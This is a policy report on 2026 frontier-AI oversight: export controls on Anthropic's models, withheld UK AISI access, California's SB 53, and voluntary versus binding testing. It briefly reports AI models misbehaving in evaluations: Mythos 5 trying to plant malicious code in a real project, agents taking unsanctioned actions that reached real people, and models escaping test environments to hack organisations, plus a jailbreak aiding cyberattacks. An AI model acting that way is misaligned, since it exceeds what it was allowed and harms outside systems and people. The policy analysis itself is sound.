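Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and three days later Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were both offline. The Commerce Department had sent the company an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department can send one without first publishing a rule.

The letter restricted access from other countries and by foreign nationals inside the United States, according to Chris McGuire, a former White House official who discussed it in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. US law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the country. Anthropic responded by cutting off all users, including Americans. It probably had no quick way to check every user's nationality, and the rule would also have applied to its own foreign staff.

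The government acted on a tip from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. He told officials that an Amazon researcher had found a jailbreak in Fable 5 that might help people carry out cyberattacks, according to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Anthropic replied that the weakness also affected models that had been on sale for months. Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026) reported that Anthropic complied but said the concern did not justify the government's response.

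Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, had assessed the research paper behind the tip at Anthropic's request. She concluded that the requests were defensive, and that Anthropic could not block them without making its models worse at fixing software. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper, so few people could check her judgement. She also signed an open letter from security specialists asking the department to lift the controls. The signatories argued that other models, including the Chinese model Kimi 2.7, had comparable abilities, so the ban would take a tool away from defenders without stopping attackers (iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*).

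The controls came off in two stages:

- On 26 June, as Albergotti and Smith (2026), in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, first reported, the government let some American companies use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for a list of trusted partners. The permission covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own.
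- On 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the restrictions. Fable 5 could return to general use, while Mythos 5 went back to a limited group of approved American organisations, according to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

To end the dispute, Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the government more early access to its models, according to a headline accompanying ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The extent of the new access and the agency receiving it are not public, and it is unclear whether the government demanded the offer or Anthropic volunteered it. Either way, Anthropic made the offer while its most advanced products were off the market, so the new access is voluntary only in a loose sense.

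Nothing public suggests that biology played any part. The reported weakness concerned hacking, the outside experts who objected worked in computer security, and Lutnick's letter, as Reddie quotes it, does not mention pathogens. Biology was still affected, because approved researchers used Mythos 5 for work that Fable 5 blocks. Officials could also use the additional early access to run biological tests.

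Export controls would be a poor tool against biological misuse because they depend on users' nationality and where they live. An American who wanted to make a pathogen would not need a licence. This gap was not apparent because Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, but a company that could verify its users' nationality might have kept serving Americans, including any who intended to misuse the models.

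The legal basis is also uncertain. Commerce has broad powers over technology with both civilian and military uses, but Congress wrote them mainly for goods, software and technical information that cross a border. Fable 5's weights stayed in the United States while people abroad used the model over the internet. Reddie argues that what counts as an export in such a case is unsettled. Anthropic complied and then negotiated, so no court ruled on the question.

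The controls lost the government some goodwill. The European Commission said that security was a shared concern and that such measures should not discriminate against partners. Anthropic lost much more, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and was then unavailable for more than two weeks. The government had acted on a private tip, without a published standard for what counted as too dangerous. That gives other developers a reason to settle officials' concerns through voluntary tests before launch.

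### Mythos 5.1 and the White House's request

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 two months after the controls ended and offered it only to vetted American organisations. The Financial Times reported about a week later that UK AISI had not received the model. A British government source told the newspaper that national security officials feared this was the start of a trend, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of the report. Some officials suspected that Anthropic had acted at the US government's request, but they had no confirmation.

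The British government avoided criticising the company. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", and pointed out that the institute had just tested GPT-6 Astra before release. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He wrote that the institute's relationships still let it test models that "represent industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. This was a sensible defence of testing only some models, but not a strong one here, because Anthropic presented Mythos 5.1 as its most advanced model for the life sciences and cybersecurity, the two fields in which the institute's tests matter most.

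Anthropic has not publicly explained the decision. It told UK AISI that no organisation outside the United States had the model, and wrote in its launch announcement that it was coordinating with the American government to expand access in the United States and abroad. The restriction to American organisations does not fully explain the decision, because Mythos 5 had been restricted in much the same way and UK AISI still tested it, as eWeek noted.

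A better explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the American government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official gave the reason as "because they're American companies" and said the policy had applied to every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

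The official's claim is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's early test of Astra. One possible explanation is that OpenAI had also submitted Astra to the American government, and officials there had finished with it before the British test began. The date of the request is not public, so Anthropic may have held Mythos 5.1 back before anyone asked. Butcher (2026) wrote in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the White House's order prompted Anthropic's decision, but the company has not confirmed this.

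An incident during UK AISI's hacking tests in July may also have contributed. Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real software project, and Anthropic then paused some of its outside hacking evaluations. The pause could explain a missing hacking test, but not why UK AISI did no biological test before launch, so the White House's request remains the more likely reason.

According to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, Politico described the request as making the companies choose whether to share models with UK AISI and risk the White House's displeasure. The choice cannot have been hard for Anthropic, because Washington had taken the company's best models off the market in June and Britain could do no more than express disappointment.

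UK AISI still had some access, because Mythos 5.1 shares its underlying model with Fable 5.1, which was on general sale. British testers could attack the public version's safeguards, as any customer could, but they could not measure the model's knowledge of biology with the safeguards off.

#### The reversal in October

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had dropped its request after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access returned after 17 days, but they count from the day Politico revealed the request. If the same policy kept Mythos 5.1 from the institute, the gap lasted at least 40 days.

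The next day Narayan said the institute was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", Google's newest. The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that he did not list the others. Nobody appears to have confirmed that UK AISI received Mythos 5.1. The institute and Anthropic published a review on 23 October, but it covered the July incident with Mythos 5.

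The reversal allowed American companies to share their models with Britain but did not require them to. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* described the change as greater latitude for developers. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, when Narayan was asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

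Anthropic's decision drew critical coverage shortly before its expected stock market listing, but there is no sign that it lost a customer or a contract. The White House lost some goodwill with an ally, then recovered most of it by reversing its decision. Britain suffered most of the harm, though it had not withdrawn from anything. The Financial Times reported in August that, even before the launch of Mythos 5.1, the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of how losing access to the newest models would affect the country.

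### What holds the arrangements together

Reputation gives companies a reason to take part, though it seems to affect what they say more than what they hand over. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), wrote to a House of Commons committee that the company greatly valued its work with UK AISI. In the same letter, White refused to give the committee an unredacted copy of a METR report on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. White cited commercial sensitivity and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied that day and asked for a confidential copy. He wrote that the refusal reinforced concerns that companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

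Useful findings give a company a more lasting reason to take part, because it benefits from them even without outside scrutiny. UK AISI has found dozens of weaknesses in models before release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. OpenAI evidently still thought working with the institute was worthwhile after the autumn's dispute. In December the institute published hacking tests of GPT-6.2 Astra that it had run with the model's safeguards switched off (Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026)). This motive weakens when a finding would delay a launch or require a costly fix. It is also weaker for tests of a model's knowledge of biology, which have led to fewer known changes than tests of safeguards.

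Companies face more pressure to cooperate with the American government than with the British one, because the American government is the larger customer and can also restrict exports. In May 2026 the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed making this pressure explicit by requiring large developers to pass a security review to be eligible for federal contracts (CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*). The review would cover weapons development as well as hacking. It would apply to companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing to train frontier models, or earn at least $500 million a year from AI.

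The plan's threat to withhold federal contracts would give developers a strong reason to cooperate, but it might not always be enough. Anthropic accepted the loss of federal business over autonomous weapons, and another company might do the same over a test it considered unreasonable. The threat also has less effect on a company that the government has already stopped buying from.

Companies may also cooperate because they hope to avoid stricter rules. This motive is stronger if they think a law is likely. Trump has rejected binding safety requirements, although in October his new AI task force said developers must report security incidents. The November elections made legislation more plausible. The Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290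 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need about 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

Fear of regulation also doesn't easily explain Anthropic's cooperation, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for AI safety legislation. A company that wants a law may still volunteer for tests, perhaps to influence what the law requires. In Britain, ministers and MPs are debating whether to require access by law, and a company that withholds a model strengthens the case for doing so. That gives UK AISI some leverage over companies, but none over the White House when it tells them to wait.

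## Whether voluntary testing can replace binding oversight

OpenAI made the clearest claim that voluntary testing can replace a law. In August 2025, California's legislature was considering SB 53, a bill on the safety of the most capable AI models. In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom dated 11 August, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked the state to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it either signed a parallel framework, such as the EU's code of practice, or entered into a "safety-oriented agreement" with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI had an agreement with CAISI and had announced a week earlier that it would sign the code.

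### The argument in OpenAI's letter

Lehane argued that the EU code already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering, so separate state rules would duplicate or contradict them. He also argued that federal testers can do things that "a state simply cannot do", because some tests require sensitive information and national security expertise. He concluded that a state that cared about safety should encourage developers to work with those testers. In a post the next day, OpenAI (2025) warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without making anyone safer.

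Lehane is right about the classified information. California has no equivalent of the NNSA, and building one would be wasteful. But this is only a reason for the state not to run its own classified tests, which SB 53 did not require. The bill required companies to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, and a state needs no security clearances to impose those rules.

The claim about similar requirements is partly right for the EU code, whose signatories agree to write a safety framework and report serious incidents to a regulator. It is much weaker for CAISI's agreements, since NIST's announcements of them do not mention publishing a framework, reporting incidents or protecting employees who raise concerns.

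The letter's proposal also depends on what a company signs, not what it does afterwards. Suppose a developer signed an agreement with CAISI in January and then gave it no models for the rest of the year. The developer would not have broken the agreement in any way a court could act on, and under Lehane's wording California would have to treat it as compliant. *The Safe Harbor Trap* (nomadsvagabonds, 2025), a critique of the letter, calls this substitution rather than harmonization. Harmonization would align definitions and cut paperwork but leave the state able to enforce its own law.

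Lehane gave no estimate of what duplication would cost. He compared the danger to the effect of the California Environmental Quality Act, which has made it much harder to build housing in the state. But that act requires lengthy reviews of individual projects, which is a far heavier burden than a duty to publish documents. His argument about duplication is somewhat stronger now that New York and Illinois have also passed laws. Lehane also argued that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws and would benefit if their American competitors had to. That may be true, but the benefit would be small if compliance were cheap.

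### What California enacted

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, seven weeks after the letter. The law does not treat an agreement with CAISI, or a signature on the EU code, as compliance. OpenAI's idea survived only in the duty to report critical incidents. *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025) describes a "compliance pathway" for that duty. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explains that California's Office of Emergency Services may designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents with equivalent or stricter reporting standards, and a developer may declare that it will follow those instead. A memorandum with CAISI is not a federal law, regulation or guidance document, so it would probably not qualify even for this purpose.

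Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had not endorsed the bill but welcomed the result as "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government". Anthropic had supported the bill.

California's *SB 53* (2025) covers developers that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, though most of its requirements apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. For each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

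The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, by giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition excludes risk from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion is close to the stricter baseline for uplift, which compares a model's help with that of an internet search.

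The legislature also found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. It responded by requiring disclosure. An analysis for the California Assembly notes that the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A company could have met that part of the law by stating that it used no outside testers for biology.

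SB 53 requires companies to publish reports but gives officials no access to models, while CAISI gets access but does not have to publish what it finds. A company that has given CAISI access has not met SB 53's publication requirement, and one that has published has not given officials access, which is the most direct answer to OpenAI's request. The two are also fairly compatible. SB 53 does not count giving a model to someone mainly for evaluation as deployment, so a company can send an unreleased model to CAISI without having to publish its report early.

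The law could also make companies more careful about how they describe government tests. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. A company would risk a penalty if it claimed CAISI had found no biological danger when CAISI had told it otherwise.

SB 53's duty to report critical safety incidents would not cover most of what a biology test can find. An incident requires actual harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. A finding that a model could guide a novice through making a virus would not qualify. The company would have to mention the problem only if it appeared in its own risk assessment, and could then redact details to protect public safety or national security.

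California's attorney general enforces the law through civil penalties (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) of up to $1 million (BillTrack50, 2025). That is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. Earlier proposals would have gone further by requiring outside audits and a "kill switch" for some models, according to the law firm Steptoe. The state partly returned to the subject in September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney) describes it as a framework for independent assessments of AI systems.

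### Voluntary and binding regimes compared

The United States had a compulsory national reporting duty from October 2023 until January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110. The order used the Defense Production Act to make developers of very large models tell the government about their training plans, the security of their weights and their red-teaming results, including any tests of whether a model made biological weapons easier to obtain. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the computing threshold was a thousand times lower than for general models. SB 53 has no such lower threshold and applies only to models trained on broad data, so a specialised model for designing proteins would probably not be covered.

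New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 resemble California's law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, finds that all three laws center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Illinois was also the first state to require annual independent audits, according to the consultancy ML Strategies. An auditor might check that a company had followed its own procedures without testing the model on biology.

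The American AI Security Act would go much further. Representatives Josh Gottheimer (D-NJ) and Mike Lawler (R-NY) introduced it on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, it would require developers to give the NSA their most powerful models before release, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The bill is still in committee.

| Regime | Who must take part | Access for testers | Who can stop a release | What is published | Penalty | Names biological weapons |
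|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI and UK AISI agreements | Nobody | Unreleased models, on terms the company accepts | Only the company | Nothing required | None | Not in NIST's May 2026 announcement |
| Executive Order 14110 (2023 to 2025) | Developers above a computing threshold | None; companies sent in their own test results | Only the company | Nothing required | None in the order; the 1950 act allows fines | Yes |
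| California SB 53 | Developers above a computing threshold, with most duties on large companies | None | Only the company | Safety framework; risk summary for each new model | Up to $1 million | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | None | Only the company | Safety framework | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Independent auditors, every year | Probably only the company | Safety framework | Probably fines, as in the other two states | Probably |
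| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models offered in the EU | The European Commission can demand it | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Summary of training data; most safety documents go to the regulator | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In its preamble and in the code of practice |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | Developers of covered models | NSA, for 30 days, or 60 with an extension | In most cases the NSA | No duty in MeriTalk's account | None in MeriTalk's account | Yes |

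The EU has the strongest powers of any regime in force, but it does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model. The maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in revenue would be $600 million in the EU, compared with $1 million in California. The three state laws let the developer decide whether to release a model. As of December 2026, no American law requires a company to let government scientists test a model for biological risk before release.

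### The case for keeping testing voluntary

Supporters of voluntary testing argue that it is faster, because officials and companies can start without waiting for a legislature and can change the terms as the technology changes. They also argue that it encourages candour, because a company may be more willing to show testers its weak points if nothing it hands over can be used to fine it or block a launch.

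Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, defended the voluntary system in evidence to Parliament on 8 July 2026. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that he said UK AISI was already getting recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. He also said legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. Within two months Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI, so his claim about pre-release access was, for a while, no longer true.

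A British statute would help if a company preferred not to cooperate. It would help less if the US government had asked the company to wait, because the company would then have to offend one of the two governments or avoid the conflict by not selling the model in Britain. Parliament would also have to decide what testers may examine. eWEEK notes that a requirement might cover only the underlying model, or also an agent with tools, passwords and network access. In biology, this is the difference between a chatbot that explains a procedure and a system that can use design software and order DNA.

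Binding oversight would need to place duties on testers as well as companies. In UK AISI's hacking tests of July 2026, AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, some of which reached real people and systems. A law that compels a company to hand over a model with its protections off should also specify who is responsible if the test goes wrong.

The American government and the AI industry took the voluntary approach furthest in the White House Accord, which Trump and six AI companies signed in September 2026. It calls on the companies to strengthen internal controls on risks including biosecurity, through internal monitoring, independent assessments and board oversight (Panjabi, 2026, *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*). Meta was able to sign it despite having no known agreement with CAISI, because the Accord is mainly about how companies supervise themselves.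 Based on Panjabi's account, a company could probably honour it without ever giving government biologists access to a model.

### The case for compulsion

Gottheimer argues for mandatory rules because some companies may not volunteer. In June 2026, on the day Trump signed Executive Order 14409, he said that models able to create "novel bioweapons" must go to the government before public release. He acknowledged that responsible companies had cooperated, but said nobody could rely on that always being the norm (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026)). In August, after AI models had broken out of their test environments and hacked real organisations, he again called for mandatory rules, including on biosecurity (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*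 (2026)).

The record supports him on this. A voluntary scheme tests the developers most willing to be tested, and they may not be the ones whose models most need it. If nine careful companies submit their models and a tenth does not, officials can report 90% participation while knowing nothing about the most worrying model. But compulsion also has a limit, because a US law would be hard to enforce against a Chinese developer that posts its model online for anyone to download.

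Gottheimer presents his bill as a way to deploy AI safely and still win the race with China. He told New Jersey 101.5 that it "isn’t about stopping AI or stifling innovation" (*NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*). The bill's reviews would cover serious cyber threats and chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Neither New Jersey 101.5 nor MeriTalk mentions nuclear weapons in its account of the reviews, which is odd given how long the NNSA has tested AI models for nuclear risk.

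Raj Panjabi, the White House's senior biosecurity official under Biden, makes a different argument, that AI has nothing comparable to the triggers for action that health officials agree on in advance. In 2023 he learned that H5N1 influenza had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village, and he had to decide whether to alert the president. He and his colleagues had already agreed that the trigger would be sustained transmission between people. They found none in the data, so they did not alert him. Bill Gates had warned that AI crossed a threshold in 2026 for helping with biological attacks, and Panjabi thinks nothing followed because nobody had decided in advance how to respond.

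He proposes three triggers:

- Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to require an expert. Panjabi pairs this with independent red-teaming before deployment, which he contrasts with voluntary disclosure by companies.
- Someone orders a dangerous AI-generated sequence from a DNA supplier, or runs it through an automated laboratory. This calls for tools that watermark and trace the output of biological design systems.
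- Proof emerges that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work. Governments should then expand screening by DNA suppliers, laboratories that work to remote orders, and makers of desktop DNA synthesizers.

Agreeing on triggers in advance is a good idea, because a rule set early is harder to bend when a company is about to launch a product, but the details need work. Independent red-teaming is a way to discover that a novice can now do an expert's job, so it can hardly be the response to the first trigger and would have to be in place beforehand. The third trigger also needs a numerical threshold. The results of the trial with 153 novices were compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling of success, so one official could call the effect "substantial" while another saw no effect. A usable trigger might be a doubling of the success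 rate in a trial large enough to detect it.

Panjabi's article also shows how much oversight depends on what companies choose to disclose. Anthropic had reported five cases of people misusing its models for biology, including one involving a researcher studying how H5N1 adapts to mammals, and banned the accounts. If none of these cases led to actual harm, SB 53 would probably not have required Anthropic to report them as incidents.

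### Voluntary testing as preparation for a law

A third group sees light rules and voluntary work as steps toward better law. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, describes an "evidence dilemma". Lawmakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report recommends letting companies design their own safeguards, making them disclose the evidence, and giving public bodies the means to check it. It presents SB 53 as a first step that will produce evidence for later laws. AEI similarly calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

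Both defend a law, so they support voluntary testing only indirectly, but their reasoning also applies to it. Before legislators can require a biology test, somebody has to know how to run one, how long it takes and what a score means. UK AISI and CAISI have learned much of this through their agreements. Skilled people can also move between parts of the system. One of the Carnegie report's writers now works at the California office that receives incident reports, though another has gone to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI.

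Testers' experience helps a legislature only if legislators hear about it. CAISI has published no detailed biology results on an American model since 2024, so its testers may know a great deal that the people drafting bills do not. The argument also has no natural end point, because there will always be a newer model that testers do not yet fully understand. A government could keep describing testing as preparation indefinitely.

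Congress could keep the skill from disappearing by giving CAISI a basis in law while leaving the testing voluntary. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a draft bill in June 2026 that would have done this and authorised $100 million a year for the centre, ten times its present budget, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The bill would also have barred states from regulating how companies develop frontier models.

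### Whether compulsion reduces candour

There is no direct evidence on whether voluntary testing can replace binding oversight, because no country has yet compelled companies to submit models for biological testing before release. The best evidence for voluntary testing is how much OpenAI and Anthropic helped testers in 2025. A law can compel a company to hand over a model and its documents, but it is much harder to compel engineers to be helpful.

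Voluntary testing does not guarantee that companies will be open either. OpenAI once gave METR only an assurance about its internal results, and in December 2026 Anthropic refused to give a parliamentary committee an unredacted report. The companies that were open in 2025 had chosen to take part, so their openness may have had more to do with the kind of companies they were than with the absence of a law.

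Binding oversight could give companies a reason to hide weaknesses in their safeguards. Under Gottheimer's bill, a company would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model, so one that reported a weakness might have to fix it before launch. In 2025, by contrast, OpenAI could release ChatGPT Agent while UK AISI was still testing it. A law could reduce the incentive to hide weaknesses by reserving its heaviest penalties for concealment, so that hiding a bad result was riskier for a company than reporting it.

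Confidentiality also helps. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, so a company can report a failure to the state without disclosing it to journalists and competitors. American pilots work under strict binding rules and still report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, partly because the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. Mandatory testing would probably reduce the informal help testers get from the companies that now cooperate most, but it would give them at least minimum access to those that cooperate least. For biological risk, that seems better than relying on voluntary testing.

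### Whether the government can test in time

Gottheimer's bill allows 30 days for a review, with one possible extension of 30 more. UK AISI estimates that automated questions and manual testing together take two to four weeks, and that full red-teaming takes several weeks after that. If "several" means four, the whole sequence would take 42 to 56 days, which is longer than the basic period but within the extended one. The trial with 153 novices had eight weeks of laboratory sessions alone, so a similar trial would have to take place separately from the review of any particular model.

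The NSA's workload would depend as much on the number of models as on the length of each review. If six companies each released a covered model every two months, the NSA would receive 36 models a year. About three would be under review at any time if each review took 30 days, and about six if each took 60. The bill also covers substantial modifications, which would add to the total. UK AISI ran out of time for some of its planned tests on GPT-6 Astra.

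If the government misses its deadline, the bill lets the developer release the model anyway. This addresses companies' reasonable fear that the agency might never finish its review. But it also means that an administration opposed to testing could defeat the bill's testing requirement for companies by leaving the reviewers too short of staff to meet the deadline.

The NSA is also an unusual choice for biology. It specialises in electronic intelligence, and most of the government's relevant scientists work in the national laboratories and health agencies. The bill does provide for coordination with the Defense Department and other officials, who might supply such scientists. A Senate bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would put its evaluation programme in the Energy Department, which oversees the laboratories. That bill would bar anyone from deploying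 an advanced system without complying, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

Gottheimer argues that private testers cannot replace the government because they lack the capacity and security clearances. He is right about classified work, but his argument is weaker for unclassified biology because SecureBio and others already run tests that government testers could use to save time.

### Whether the agreements have delayed laws

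OpenAI tried, in a letter, to use its agreement with CAISI to avoid state duties. Narayan also cited Britain's existing access when he explained why it had not legislated. SB 53 became weaker in the weeks after OpenAI's letter. At the end of August 2025, an Assembly committee removed its requirement for outside audits, which would not have taken effect until 2030, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to nomadsvagabonds. But the letter went to the governor, not the committee, and there is no evidence that it caused the changes.

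Other evidence suggests that voluntary agreements do not prevent binding laws. California, New York and Illinois all passed AI laws while the agreements were in force. Anthropic, one of the first companies to sign with CAISI, supported California's SB 53. Biometric Update reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules "too blunt" and urged Congress to make developers disclose how they test their models. Gottheimer criticized Trump's order for being voluntary, so a weak scheme may sometimes lead to a stronger one.

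The American laws that have passed deal with disclosure, incidents and audits. None of them gives the government access to an unreleased model, which is the one thing the voluntary agreements provide. The agreements may have made such a law seem unnecessary, but the gap might well exist without them, because states have no classified knowledge to test with and Trump opposes binding requirements.

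Congress may soon provide a better test. By 1 December 2026 Democrats had won at least 259 House seats, still 31 short of the number needed to override a veto there, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring reports interest from both parties in rules for frontier models, but expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

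The bills closest to the leadership would not require biological tests. Representative Ted Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants to pass his AI Kill Switch Act before the current Congress ends. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system after a serious incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The incident must happen outside red-teaming and other structured testing, so an alarming result in a CAISI biology test would not be enough to trigger an order.

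The original version of Trahan and Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, which grew out of their June draft, would have stopped states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting requirements on developers. OpenAI had asked California for a single federal system in place of state rules, and the bill would have provided much of that, though through a law rather than a voluntary agreement. In November Trahan proposed letting states keep any rules stricter than the federal ones. Obernolte had not agreed by the start of December, and Lau and colleagues relay a report that Trahan may go ahead without him.
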